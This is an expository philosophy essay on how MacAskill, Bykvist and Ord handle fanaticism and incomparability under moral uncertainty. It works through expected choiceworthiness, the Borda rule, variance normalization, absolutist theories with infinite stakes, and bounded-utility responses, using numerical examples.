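# Krister Bykvist, William MacAskill and Toby Ord on fanaticism and infectious incomparability under moral uncertainty

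## The rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what morality requires, rather than about the facts. Someone with £20 may know that it would buy either a pleasant restaurant meal or four bed nets that protect eight children against malaria for two years, and still not know how strong our duties to distant strangers are. More facts would not resolve this uncertainty, but the person has to choose anyway. Philosophers have asked whether there is a sensible way to do so, much as decision theory offers a sensible way to place a bet.

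In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that people unsure which moral theory is true should weigh each theory by how likely it is to be true and how much is at stake if it is. Chapter 6 discusses two threats to this view. One is fanaticism, where a very improbable theory determines the choice because its claimed stakes are vast. The other is infectious incomparability, where a theory that leaves options unranked causes gaps in the overall ranking.

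Bykvist, MacAskill and Ord published the book jointly, but its chapters draw on different earlier work. According to the acknowledgements, chapters 2 to 6 are based in part on MacAskill's doctoral thesis, many passages of which cited unpublished work by Ord, and part of chapter 6 comes from a 2013 article by MacAskill. Bykvist's earlier papers contributed to chapter 1, on whether there is a distinctive "ought" for the morally uncertain, and chapter 7, on metaethics. Chapter 6 should therefore be attributed to all three jointly rather than to Bykvist in particular.

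### From credences to a choice

The framework starts with a set of options and a set of moral theories. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1, and the decision-maker has one in each theory. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a given theory. The term is deliberately neutral, since a utilitarian may spell out those reasons in terms of welfare and a Kantian in terms of duty. The expected choiceworthiness of an option A is then

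EC(A) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

where C(Tᵢ) is the person's credence in theory Tᵢ, CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of A according to Tᵢ, and the sum runs over every theory in which the person has some credence. To maximize expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is to choose the option for which this sum is highest.

In one of the book's cases, Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, Anne (a human) and Charlotte (a chimpanzee). Giving it all to Anne produces 50 units of welfare, giving it all to Charlotte produces 100, and splitting it produces 49 for each. Susan is sure that welfare adds up, but she gives equal credence to the view that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and the view that it counts fully. If it counts for nothing, the options score 50 (Anne), 0 (Charlotte) and 49 (split). If it counts fully, they score 50, 100 and 98. The averages are 50, 50 and 73.5, so the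 rule favors splitting by a wide margin, even though Susan is certain that splitting is not the best option. She would never split the drug under two simpler rules, "follow the theory you find most likely" and "choose the option most likely to be right". MacAskill and colleagues count this heavily against both, and it is hard to disagree.

MacAskill and colleagues favor an average over other compromises because they see no reason to treat moral uncertainty differently from other uncertainty. Expected utility theory, which averages the value of outcomes weighted by their probability, is the orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. This reasoning applies even if moral truths are necessary truths, so that there is no real "chance" of utilitarianism being correct. The thousandth digit of π is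 also a matter of necessity, but someone who has not worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is a 7.

They add the case of a diner who thinks it wrong to eat a person and is unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to find out which kind she had before deciding what to eat, which seems bizarre.

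The parity argument supports MEC only to the extent that expected utility theory is correct. Bykvist, MacAskill and Ord accept this and present the plain weighted sum as a default. If a risk-averse rule proved correct for ordinary gambles, they would adopt the analogous rule for moral uncertainty. Even someone who accepts expected utility theory can be risk-averse about choiceworthiness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because utility must rise with choiceworthiness but need not rise in proportion to it.

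### A museum and a spa

In *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism*, a 2023 guest essay for an online textbook, Bykvist gives the example of someone who can visit a museum and enjoy a higher pleasure, or visit a spa and enjoy a slightly more intense lower one. She is certain that pleasure is what matters, but unsure whether the true form of hedonism is John Stuart Mill's qualitative version, on which higher pleasures have extra value, or a quantitative version, on which they don't.

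| | Qualitative hedonism | Quantitative hedonism |
|---|---|---|
| Museum | 10 | 4 |
| Spa | 2 | 5 |

Bykvist explains the choice by appealing to a morally conscientious person, whose preferences match the values at stake. She prefers the museum if Mill is right and the spa if Mill is wrong, and the first preference is stronger because the difference in value is 8 rather than 1. Since she gives the two possibilities equal credence, she chooses the museum.

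MEC also settles the uneven cases. Let p be her credence in qualitative hedonism. The museum has an expected choiceworthiness of 10p + 4(1 − p), and the spa 2p + 5(1 − p). The museum scores higher when 8p > 1 − p, or p > 1/9. At a credence of 0.2, the museum scores 5.2 and the spa 4.4, so under MEC she should go to the museum even though she is 80% confident that quantitative hedonism is true, and hence that the spa is the better choice. At 0.1, the spa narrowly wins, with 4.7 to the museum's 4.6.

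People accept the same reasoning about ordinary risks, even if it may sound perverse here. Bykvist imagines a driver, Julia, who could speed around a blind corner and thinks there is a 0.2 probability that someone is crossing the road. Speeding is worth −20 if someone is there and 15 if not, while driving slowly is worth 10 either way. The expected values are 8 for speeding and 10 for driving slowly, so she should drive slowly even though the road is probably clear.

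In general, if the options differ by d₁ on one theory and by d₂ the other way on its rival, the rule selects the option that ranks higher on the first theory once credence in that theory exceeds d₂/(d₁ + d₂). Adding 100 to both numbers in a column changes nothing, because only differences count, but multiplying both changes this threshold. Fanaticism arises because a large enough difference makes the threshold tiny. If the museum's advantage were 8,000 instead of 8, a credence of just over 1 in 8,001 would be enough to select the museum.

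Much therefore depends on whether the two columns share a unit. Bykvist thinks they can here, since both hedonisms are about goodness for individuals. But he thinks such comparisons seem impossible for theories as different as utilitarianism and Kantianism.

### When the numbers are missing

MEC requires each theory to supply meaningful differences in choiceworthiness. It also requires intertheoretic comparisons, which compare how much is at stake on one theory with how much is at stake on another. Often one or both are missing. On Kant's ethics, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but MacAskill and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to ask which difference is larger. They call a theory like this, which only ranks options, ordinal.

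For ordinal theories, Bykvist, MacAskill and Ord use the Borda rule, a voting method. An option's score on a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The decision-maker multiplies each score by their credence in the theory, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total.

Their example is a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent while a crowd outside threatens a deadly riot. She can convict, call a retrial or acquit. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks the options in that order, 34% in one that ranks retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction, and 31% in one that ranks acquittal first, then retrial, then conviction. The totals are −0.60 for conviction, 0.68 for a retrial and −0.08 for acquittal. The retrial therefore wins, whereas following the most likely theory would mean convicting a man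 she is confident is innocent. The retrial is the right result, because every theory ranks it first or second.

Voting theorists often prefer methods that elect whichever candidate beats every other head to head. Bykvist, MacAskill and Ord reject these methods because becoming more confident in a theory can lead them to select an option that is worse by that theory's standards, which never happens under the Borda rule.

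Other theories are interval-scale, which means the relative sizes of differences are meaningful, so one can say that the gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C. Two such theories may still lack a common unit. Saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one on both utilitarianism and prioritarianism (on which benefits to the worse off count for more), but this agreement doesn't fix an exchange rate between the theories. Suppose the prioritarian values a life at the square root of the years lived. Nine more years for a 16-year-old are then worth √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian and 9 to the utilitarian. For a 64-year-old, the figures are about 0.54 and 9, so the exchange rate depends on whom one saves.

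Here MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord turn to variance normalization, which they call variance voting. In the basic case, the set of available options is finite and each option counts equally. They subtract the mean from each theory's scores for those options and divide by the standard deviation, which gives every theory the same variance. They then apply MEC to the rescaled scores. Their example of two theories, with 50% credence in each, shows why this differs from the alternatives; the last column gives the average after rescaling.

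| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Rescaled average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | −0.30 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 0.59 |
| C | 0 | 100 | −0.30 |

C would come out best on the raw numbers, but only because Theory 2 happens to be written with larger ones. The Borda rule yields a three-way tie because it ignores that B is nearly as good as the best option on both theories. Variance normalization takes this into account and selects B.

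The rationale for equalizing variance is that theories held with equal credence should have equal influence when there is no fact about which has more at stake. A theory on which all options are equally good has no influence, so one can measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from all being equal. For a given set of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, so theories with equal variance have equal influence. Equalizing the gap between best and worst, as the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed, works less well because it favours theories that place nearly every option at one extreme or the other.

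When there are only two options, such as the museum and the spa, the method always rescales a theory's scores to 1 and −1. If the two hedonisms were incomparable, choosing the museum would therefore require a credence above 1/2, instead of 1/9, in the theory that favors it. The rule would recommend the option that is better according to the more likely theory.

Both methods are sensitive to how options are listed. Suppose a bystander can stop a runaway trolley by flicking a switch. In one of the book's cases, the Borda rule favours flicking the switch, but if flicking it left and flicking it right count as two options, switching loses to doing nothing. Bykvist, MacAskill and Ord fix this by giving each option a size, with the sizes adding up to 1, so that the two ways of flicking the switch share the size of the original option. This also lets them handle infinite sets of options.

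They are less sure about restricting the list to options actually available, and do so only tentatively. The restriction makes the rules usable, since nobody can survey every conceivable act, but it also means that removing an option that would not have been chosen can change the choice. In a hiring case with three applicants, the Borda rule selects C, but if A withdraws, it selects B.

For people who have credence in theories of several kinds, Bykvist, MacAskill and Ord propose, again tentatively, a single-step procedure. It gives the Borda scores of ordinal theories the same variance as the scores of interval-scale theories, treating each group of mutually comparable theories as one block when equalizing variance, and then takes the expectation over all the theories. MacAskill had at first regarded ordinal and incomparable theories as reasons to reject MEC as a general account, but the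 book adopts an extended version of it.

### A universal scale

These substitutes will be necessary less often than sceptics suppose if the book's account of intertheoretic comparisons is right. That account draws on a debate about mass. Some philosophers hold that facts about mass are fundamentally facts about relations between objects, such as one being heavier than another. Others hold that each object has its own intrinsic quantity of mass, so a world in which everything was twice as massive would be a different world. MacAskill and colleagues take the second view of choiceworthiness. An option would have one amount of choiceworthiness if utilitarianism were true and perhaps another if Kantianism were, and both amounts lie on a universal scale that does not depend on which theory is true.

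If so, two theories can agree on every ranking and every ratio of differences and still disagree about how much is at stake. The book calls the second theory an amplification of the first when, for every option A, CW₂(A) = k × CW₁(A) + c, with k greater than 1. For example, someone who values her family's welfare above that of strangers might become an impartial utilitarian. She might conclude that her family matters only as much as she had thought strangers did, or that strangers matter as much as she had thought her family did. She would make the same choices on either view, but everything would matter more on the second. In the museum case, amplifying quantitative hedonism tenfold changes its scores to 40 and 50, which raises the threshold for going to the museum from 1/9 to 5/9. Variance normalization would erase the difference between a theory and its amplification, so MacAskill, Bykvist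 and Ord offer it only as a procedure for incomparable theories, not as an account of how theories actually compare.

The universal scale explains what would make a comparison between theories true, but not which comparisons are true. Bykvist, MacAskill and Ord reduce the question of how utilitarianism compares with a theory of rights to the question of how to distribute credence over the many amplifications of each. They would answer it with the ordinary methods of ethics, namely intuitions about cases and theoretical argument. The scale does not make the substitutes redundant, since someone who doubts that choiceworthiness is an intrinsic quantity may still face theories with no common unit.

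The account also sets no upper limit on k. Bykvist, MacAskill and Ord consider a prioritarianism on which a year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country is worth a million times as much as on utilitarianism, and they reasonably call it implausible. But implausible theories still count in the sum, and a low credence limits their influence only if it shrinks faster than the stakes grow.

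## How a tiny credence in an absolutist theory can decide every choice

If a theory's stakes are infinite, an ordinary low credence in it cannot offset them. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone else. Doug is almost certain of utilitarianism, on which saving the ten is worth 10 and telling the lie is worth −0.01. But he has a very small credence in an absolutist theory, one that forbids some kind of act whatever the consequences. On this theory, saving lives is good and saving more is better, but nobody may ever lie to do so.

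The most natural way to put such a ban into numbers is to give lying a value of minus infinity. If each life is worth 1 and lying has only a finite penalty, lying becomes permissible once it would save enough lives, so the ban is not absolute.

| | Utilitarianism (99%) | Absolutism (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | 9.99 | −∞ |
| Don't lie | 0 | 0 |

The expected choiceworthiness of lying is 0.99 × 9.99 + 0.01 × (−∞), which is minus infinity, and that of not lying is 0. Under MEC, Doug should therefore let ten people die. He should do so even if his credence in absolutism is one in a trillion, which seems absurd.

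A large finite penalty can have the same effect. If Doug has 1% credence in the rival theory, utilitarianism contributes about 9.89 to the expected choiceworthiness of lying, so any penalty above about 989 outweighs it. More generally, if his credence in the rival theory is p, the penalty has to exceed 9.99(1 − p)/p, which is about 10 million when p is one in a million. A low enough credence can keep any finite penalty from outweighing utilitarianism's contribution, but an infinite penalty outweighs it at every positive real credence.

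### Large but finite stakes

Population ethics provides a realistic finite case. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, consider someone who is unsure how to rank possible futures with different numbers of people. On the Total View, the value of a future is the sum of everyone's well-being. On a person-affecting view, only the well-being of people who exist anyway counts, so creating new people has no value in itself. Greaves and Ord assume that a benefit to an existing person is worth the same on both views, then take the expectation, as in MEC.

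Suppose that the present generation could give up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being to reduce the probability of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. If humanity avoids extinction, it can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion people per century, each living for 100 years, which makes 70 trillion future lives. If those lives are about as good as present ones, the reduction in risk is worth 700 million lives on the Total View, and the present generation gives up the equivalent of 7 million. The sacrifice is therefore a net gain of 693 million lives on the Total View and a loss of 7 million on the person-affecting view, a ratio of 99 to 1. Someone should make the sacrifice even if her credence in the Total View is only a little over 1% of her credence in the person-affecting view.

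Their figures for settling space are more speculative and much more lopsided. They imagine 100,000 new planets, each settled for 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. Settling them would lower the quality of life on Earth by 10% for a century. The stakes are then about 100 million times as high on the Total View, so a credence in it of about 1 in 100 million is enough to decide the choice.

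These ratios depend on how we compare value across the two views. Greaves and Ord find that one view overpowers the other much less easily if we rescale theories to give them equal influence, and they leave open whether this would happen in practice. But as the number of possible future people grows, the stakes on the Total View grow without limit, while the stakes on the rival views they consider stay bounded or shrink. For any fixed exchange rate and any credence above zero in the Total View, there is a population large enough for it to prevail, together with similar views on which a new life improves the world only if it is good enough. So fanaticism would remain even if we ruled out theories with infinite stakes.

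The philosopher Brian Hedden, whom MacAskill and colleagues quote, gives a starker example. Someone can quadruple a world population of 6 billion, but doing so would halve average happiness. If one unit of total happiness on the Total View is worth one unit of average happiness on the view that only the average matters, MEC recommends quadrupling the population unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident that only the average matters, a result Hedden calls crazy. A credence of about 1 in 12 billion in the Total View would settle the matter.

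A low threshold is not objectionable in itself, though. People sensibly insure their homes even though they have well under a 1% chance of ever claiming. Greaves and Ord think extinction risk resembles insurance, because the Total View is a serious theory that probably deserves a credence of at least 1%, and its verdict here is hardly repugnant. They contrast this with Pascal's Mugging, a case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a stranger promises any finite reward you name in exchange for your wallet. They also contrast it with letting a minuscule credence that burning cats for fun is very good decide what one does.

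This distinction seems right, but it doesn't rescue Doug. His 1% credence may look like the chance of a house fire, but with an infinite penalty the verdict would be the same at any credence above zero that a real number can express. Greaves and Ord also concede that population ethics has its own version of the mugging. However small one's credence in the Total View, the rule ranks some vast population of people with barely good lives above any given population of very happy ones. (With credence in views that set a higher bar for new lives, their lives need only be barely above an averaged bar.)

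### When every option may be infinitely wrong

Doug's problem gets worse when he considers other absolutist theories. He should presumably also have some credence in a theory on which it is absolutely wrong to let the ten people die, which gives not lying an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity as well. There may also be theories on which each option is infinitely right. Each option's expected choiceworthiness is then a sum containing both plus and minus infinity, which has no defined value because 1% of infinity is just as large as 99% of it.

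In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) calls this problem infinitarian paralysis, Bostrom's term. MacAskill and colleagues expect it to affect every decision a real person faces, since the person will have some credence that any given option is infinitely wrong and some that it is infinitely right. MEC could then never recommend one option over another. They therefore write that the fanaticism problem "simply breaks MEC", rather than just producing counterintuitive results.

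One solution is to choose the option for which the probability of infinite value minus the probability of infinite disvalue is greatest. Baker objects that this rule ignores finite value and disvalue. For example, it ranks a guarantee of an astronomical but finite amount of good below an option with a tiny chance of infinite value, an even tinier chance of infinite disvalue, and a near certainty of enormous suffering.

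Another way out is to use a number system in which infinite quantities behave more like ordinary ones. In surreal arithmetic there is an infinite number ω such that half of ω is less than ω, and ω − ω = 0. Suppose Doug has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying, 0.1% in an absolute duty to rescue, and 98.9% in utilitarianism, and that violating either absolute rule scores −ω. Lying then has an expected choiceworthiness of 9.88 − 0.01ω, and not lying has −0.001ω. Not lying is better, because 0.009ω is larger than any finite number. Doug now has an answer, but his credence in utilitarianism had no effect on it. If he swapped his credences in the two absolutist theories, he should lie, and utilitarianism would still have no effect. As Baker points out, removing the paralysis in this way brings fanaticism back.

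### Accepting the conclusion or denying the credence

Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, argued that we should choose which theory to act on by considering both how probable each theory is and how much is at stake on it. This is an attractive way to deal with nihilism, because we lose nothing by ignoring a theory on which nothing matters, even if it is probable. But the same reasoning gives great influence to theories on which a great deal matters, however unlikely they are. MacAskill and colleagues credit Ross with first raising this fanaticism problem and discuss two responses from his article.

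One response is to accept the conclusion, as Blaise Pascal did when he argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to seek belief in God. The other is to say that a rational person would give a fanatical theory no credence, or only an infinitesimal one, which is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number.

MacAskill and colleagues find it deeply implausible that everyone should have zero or infinitesimal credence in absolutism. On the standard view, someone with zero credence in a claim is certain that no evidence could ever change their mind. But it is easy to imagine evidence for absolutism. All our intellectual peers might come to accept it after long reflection, or God might announce that it is true. Infinitesimal credences conflict with standard Bayesianism, which represents credences by real numbers. They also seem overconfident,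 since philosophers as able as Immanuel Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe held absolutist views, on at least some readings. If even some people should have a small but ordinary credence in absolutism, they still face the problem.

These arguments are convincing, but the case against accepting the conclusion is weaker. MacAskill and colleagues reject this response mainly because of paralysis, since there is no Pascalian conclusion to accept if every option has an undefined score. But this depends on treating all infinities as the same size. With surreal numbers the conclusion is well defined, and someone with Ross's tolerance for counterintuitive results could accept it. The remaining objection is the intuition that Doug should lie, which is strong but does not show that MEC is unworkable.

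### The same problem under empirical uncertainty

MacAskill and colleagues give three replies of their own, without claiming to have fully solved the problem. Their main reply is that fanaticism also arises under ordinary empirical uncertainty. Nobody should have zero credence in an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers, or in future science producing infinite or astronomical amounts of good. They think decision theory has no wholly satisfactory way of handling such possibilities. The standard proposal is to put upper and lower bounds on value, but this makes choices depend oddly on facts about the past and leads to bizarre recommendations near the bounds. Still, they believe the best solution for empirical uncertainty is likely to be the best one for moral uncertainty too, in which case fanaticism would not be a distinctive problem for moral uncertainty.

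This is a fair answer to someone who accepts expected value reasoning about ordinary risks and objects only to using it for moral uncertainty. It also fits their original argument for MEC, which was that we should treat the two kinds of uncertainty alike. If that analogy supports MEC where expected value reasoning works well, we should also expect MEC to have trouble where expected value reasoning does.

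This reply is less effective against someone comparing MEC with other rules for moral uncertainty. The rule "Follow the theory you find most likely" gives poor advice in the case of the doctor with two patients, but it would never let a tiny credence in absolutism decide what Doug should do. The reply also relies on a solution that nobody has found yet, and Baker doubts that the existing candidates carry over to moral theories. Even a successful solution might leave much of the domination in place. Greaves and Ord think that Pascal's Mugging justifies only a modest revision of expected value theory, one that still lets us insure our homes. Such a revision might well leave the 1% threshold for extinction risk unchanged.

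### Absolutism as a mere ranking

In their next reply, MacAskill and colleagues suggest that absolutism may be an ordinal theory. It would rank every option that involves lying below every option that violates no constraint, but there would be no fact about how much worse lying is, and so no infinity to put into the sum. They would instead use the Borda rule, the voting method they apply to ordinal theories.

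Under their procedure for combining ordinal and interval-scale theories, each theory's scores again become 1 and −1, because there are only two options. The credence-weighted total is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 for lying and −0.98 for not lying, so Doug should lie.

The drawback is that the number of lives no longer matters. Doug should lie if his credence in utilitarianism is 51% and refrain if it is 49%, whether the lie would save ten people or ten million. An absolutist might welcome this, but MEC was supposed to take account of the stakes.

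Absolutist theories also probably contain more than rankings. Someone who thinks that lying is never permissible can still think that saving ten lives is ten times as good as saving one. Tarsney argues in *Vive la Différence?* that moral theories can have many more structures than the ordinal and simple numerical ones on which the literature has focused, including structures in which values have more than one dimension. A natural example is a theory on which avoiding lies always comes first and lives saved are measured on a separate scale. Treating this theory as only a ranking discards information, whereas MacAskill and colleagues want to use all the information that a theory provides.

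Rosenqvist (2024), in a review of *William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, Moral Uncertainty*, questions whether MEC needs to accommodate ordinal theories. Rosenqvist's example is the claim that humans and animals should sometimes be treated differently, depending on the context. Someone who believes this cannot use it to rank options, but the sensible response is to make the claim more precise rather than devise a decision rule that can handle it. Perhaps we should likewise require ordinal theories to supply the quantities that MEC needs, which would also keep the rule simpler and easier to apply.

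The suggestion is less compelling for ordinal theories than for vague claims, because a complete ranking already identifies the best option. But if it is right, this reply to fanaticism is unavailable. An absolutist who has to supply quantities can choose either a finite penalty, which abandons the absolute ban, or an infinite one, which restores the original problem.

Even if ordinal theories are acceptable as they stand, Doug may be unsure whether the best form of absolutism is ordinal or has infinite stakes. If he has any ordinary credence in a version with infinite stakes that is comparable with utilitarianism, that version will dominate his decision. So the reply works only for someone who can almost completely rule out such versions, and MacAskill and colleagues have already argued against that kind of confidence.

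### Two ways to scale utilitarianism

In the last reply, MacAskill and colleagues accept that lying has infinite severity on absolutism and reconsider how the theories compare. In the original table, saving a life is assumed to be worth the same on both, which makes a lie infinitely worse on absolutism than on utilitarianism. We could instead assume that a lie is equally bad on both. Avoiding a lie is still infinitely more important than saving a life on absolutism, but only because saving a life now has infinitesimal value on that theory. On utilitarianism, saving ten lives is worth many lies, so more is at stake on utilitarianism and Doug should lie.

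Bykvist, MacAskill and Ord find it more intuitive to match the theories on the value of a life, but they aren't certain. Doug should therefore divide his credence in utilitarianism between a life-matched version and a lie-matched version. To calculate the result, they represent choiceworthiness as pairs of numbers. The first number has lexical priority, so the second matters only when the first numbers are equal. Thus (1, 0) beats (0, 1,000,000), and (1, 5) beats (1, 4).

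| Theory | Score for lying |
|---|---|
| Life-matched utilitarianism | (0, 9.9) |
| Lie-matched utilitarianism | (99, 0) |
| Absolutism | (−1, 10) |

Let u₁ be Doug's credence in the life-matched version, u₂ his credence in the lie-matched version, and a his credence in absolutism. The expected choiceworthiness of lying is

(99u₂ − a, 9.9u₁ + 10a).

Not lying scores (0, 0) on all three theories, so lying wins if 99u₂ is greater than a. If the two are equal, lying still wins because its second number is positive. Doug should therefore lie as long as his credence in lie-matched utilitarianism is at least one 99th of his credence in absolutism. If his credence in absolutism is 1%, that threshold is about 0.0101%.

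The table contains a small error. If a lie has a disvalue of 0.01, as the case describes, the net value of lying is 9.99 on the life-matched version. Rescaling so that a lie has a disvalue of 1 means multiplying by 100, which gives 999 on the lie-matched version and a threshold of 1/999. The table's figures of 9.9 and 99 would be correct if a lie had a disvalue of 0.1. The correction strengthens the reply, since Doug would then need a credence of only about 0.001%.

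The more serious problem is that Doug's tiny credence in the lie-matched version decides the answer, even though he is almost certain that he should lie. With the printed numbers, if that credence is 0.01%, the first number is 0.0099 − 0.01, which is slightly negative, so he should let ten people die. If the credence is 0.02%, the first number is 0.0198 − 0.01, which is positive, so he should lie. In both cases he has about 98.98% credence or more in life-matched utilitarianism, but that theory can only break ties.

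The reply gives the intuitive verdict by letting one improbable view outweigh another. It can just as easily give a verdict that an absolutist would call fanatical. Suppose that someone is 99.99% confident in absolutism and 0.01% confident in lie-matched utilitarianism, with a lie being as bad as losing 0.01 of a life. If a lie would save 200 people, it scores 19,999 on lie-matched utilitarianism. The first number is 0.0001 × 19,999 − 0.9999, or about 1, so she should lie despite being almost certain that lying is never permissible.

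The reply also doesn't prevent absolutism from dominating again. Suppose Doug's 1% credence is in an amplification of absolutism, with its stakes multiplied by 100,000. The ban then contributes −1,000 to the first number. Even if all his credence in utilitarianism were in the lie-matched version, the ten lives would contribute only 0.99 × 999, or about 989. Doug could say that such an amplification deserves far less than 1% credence, but he would then be relying on low credence to offset large stakes, as in the finite cases.

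The pairs also fit poorly with the universal scale. In a footnote, MacAskill and colleagues credit Christian Tarsney with asking how the two are related. They accept that two-dimensional choiceworthiness may be incompatible with their account of what makes intertheoretic comparisons true. If it is, they say, this reply makes sense only on another account, such as one that treats choiceworthiness as an absolute quantity with several dimensions.

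## Whether solutions from decision theory carry over to moral theories

The book's main reply to fanaticism is to borrow whatever solution works best for empirical uncertainty. This assumes that decision theorists have an acceptable solution, and that it still works when someone is unsure which moral theory is true. Philosophers have disputed both assumptions.

### What it costs to avoid fanaticism

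One response is to accept fanaticism. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund speculative physics research, which has a tiny chance of letting blissful lives continue forever. He defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, a chance ε of some large enough finite value V, with nothing otherwise, is better than v for certain.

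Expected value theory implies fanaticism, since V only has to exceed v/ε. But Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism even if we reject expected value theory. Saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain. Cutting the probability by the same proportion again, in return for vastly more lives, seems better still. After about 14 million such trades, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If each trade is an improvement and betterness is transitive, this last gamble is better than saving one life for certain.

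Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of risky choice has at least one of three faults. It may be reckless, and recommend giving up any sure thing for a chance, however tiny, of something enormous enough. It may be timid, and permit passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may deny that betterness is transitive. Anyone who hopes to borrow a solution to fanaticism from decision theory therefore has to accept timidity or intransitivity.

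Wilkinson admits that refusing one of the 14 million trades might be only a minor drawback of rejecting fanaticism. His more ambitious argument concerns a donor who rejects fanaticism, cares about the total value in all of history, and is very unsure how much value there was in the ancient Indus Valley. Her choice cannot affect that amount, but it is part of the total. If her uncertainty is wide enough, the gamble on V is at least as likely as the sure thing to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some totals. Nearly all decision theorists agree that this makes the gamble better. Yet she knows that if she studied the Indus Valley until she was certain of the amount, she would no longer prefer the gamble, whatever she had learned. It seems irrational to keep a preference that she knows she would lose if she had more information.

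This argument needs an unusual kind of uncertainty. Wilkinson's example is a Cauchy distribution, which has such heavy tails that its mean is undefined, and a critic of fanaticism could deny that anyone should have such credences about the Bronze Age. The argument also relies on adding up value across history, which makes sense on the Total View, but the strength of a Kantian reason not to lie doesn't depend on the welfare of people who died long ago. The chain of trades carries over to moral uncertainty more easily, because we can replace each probability with a credence in a moral theory.

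Bykvist's own later position is more cautious than either MEC or Wilkinson's view. He imagines someone with a credence far below one in a trillion that brushing their teeth will cause an enormous disaster, perhaps through chaotic effects. If the disaster is bad enough, not brushing maximizes expected value. Bykvist responds that one "need not adopt an unrestricted expected value account" to agree that expected value gives the right answer in ordinary cases, such as the driver at the blind corner, though he says the full justification will have to be more complex.

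He doesn't say what the restriction should be. In a note, he points out that the conclusion about brushing doesn't follow if there is also a minuscule chance of a fantastically good outcome, because the two chances then cancel out. But they cancel exactly only if the products of probability and value are equal, and even a slight difference can still outweigh the benefits of brushing. The restriction also has to be compatible with his view that people who are fairly confident they have no duty to donate should often donate anyway, given what is at stake if they are wrong.

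### Putting a limit on the stakes

Baker starts with the standard proposal, which is to put upper and lower bounds on value. The obvious moral analogue is that every theory's choiceworthiness scores are bounded, but some serious theories, such as the Total View, have unbounded scores. A morally uncertain person may find a bounded version more plausible, but she then has two theories to consider. If she has any ordinary credence in the unbounded one, it can still dominate the sum.

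Another proposal is to leave the theories as they are and instead put the bound on her own attitude to choiceworthiness. Baker takes this proposal more seriously and illustrates it with a simple case.

| | Moderate theory (credence 0.99999) | Fanatical theory (credence 0.00001) |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 5 |
| Option B | 5 | 1,000,000 |

The expected choiceworthiness of A is about 10 and that of B is about 15, so MEC selects B even though she is almost certain that A is better. Suppose she first converts each score x into a utility of 100 × tanh(x/100). This function is close to x for small scores and levels off at 100 for large ones. The 10 becomes 9.97, the 5s barely change, and the million becomes 100. Expected utility is then about 9.97 for A and 5 for B, so she chooses A. The conversion also works if the fanatical theory's stakes are infinite.

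However, the function almost eliminates some differences she should care about. In Baker's second case, one option is worth 100,000 on a theory with credence 0.49 and nothing on its rival. The other is worth nothing on that theory and 10,000 on the rival, which has credence 0.51. The first option's expected choiceworthiness is 49,000 and the second's is 5,100, and intuitively the first is clearly better. But the function converts both 100,000 and 10,000 to almost exactly 100, so the expected utilities are about 49 and 51 and she has to choose the second. A different function would fix this example, but any bounded function has to flatten out somewhere.

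A further difficulty is that the choice now depends on where zero is on the scale, so the bound doesn't reliably prevent even the kind of verdict it was meant to prevent. Suppose we add 500 to both of the moderate theory's scores in the table, making them 510 and 505. The difference is still 5, so MEC ranks the options as before. But the curve is almost flat at this height, and the two utilities differ by less than 0.0008. The fanatical theory's utilities differ by about 95, which at a credence of 0.00001 comes to 0.00095. This is slightly more, so the bounded rule now selects B.

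Baker also considers the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, on which a cautious person gives less weight to improbable gains. If such a person squares probabilities, for example, the fanatical theory's weight falls from one in 100,000 to one in 10 billion. She would then choose A in the original table, but would switch back to B if B's score on the fanatical theory rose above roughly 50 billion. She could avoid this by rounding tiny probabilities down to zero, but then she would treat an almost certain gain of a penny with a tiny chance of doom as equivalent to a certain gain of a penny.

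### Ignoring theories known to be false

Most people would say they know Pascal's mugger is lying. Some philosophers think that a decision-maker may leave out possibilities she knows to be false, even if her credence in them is above zero. Baker accepts that this might deal with the mugger but denies that we know every high-stakes moral theory to be false. For all we know, absolutism might be true, and so might longtermism, on which many present choices have extremely high stakes because they affect countless future people.

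His more interesting examples are amplifications, which keep a theory's rankings but multiply its stakes. We usually judge moral theories by their verdicts about cases, the explanations behind those verdicts, and virtues such as simplicity. A theory and its amplification are about equal on all of these, so little besides raw intuition can count against the amplification. The mugger's case really is different, because his story explains the evidence far less well than the hypothesis that he is lying.

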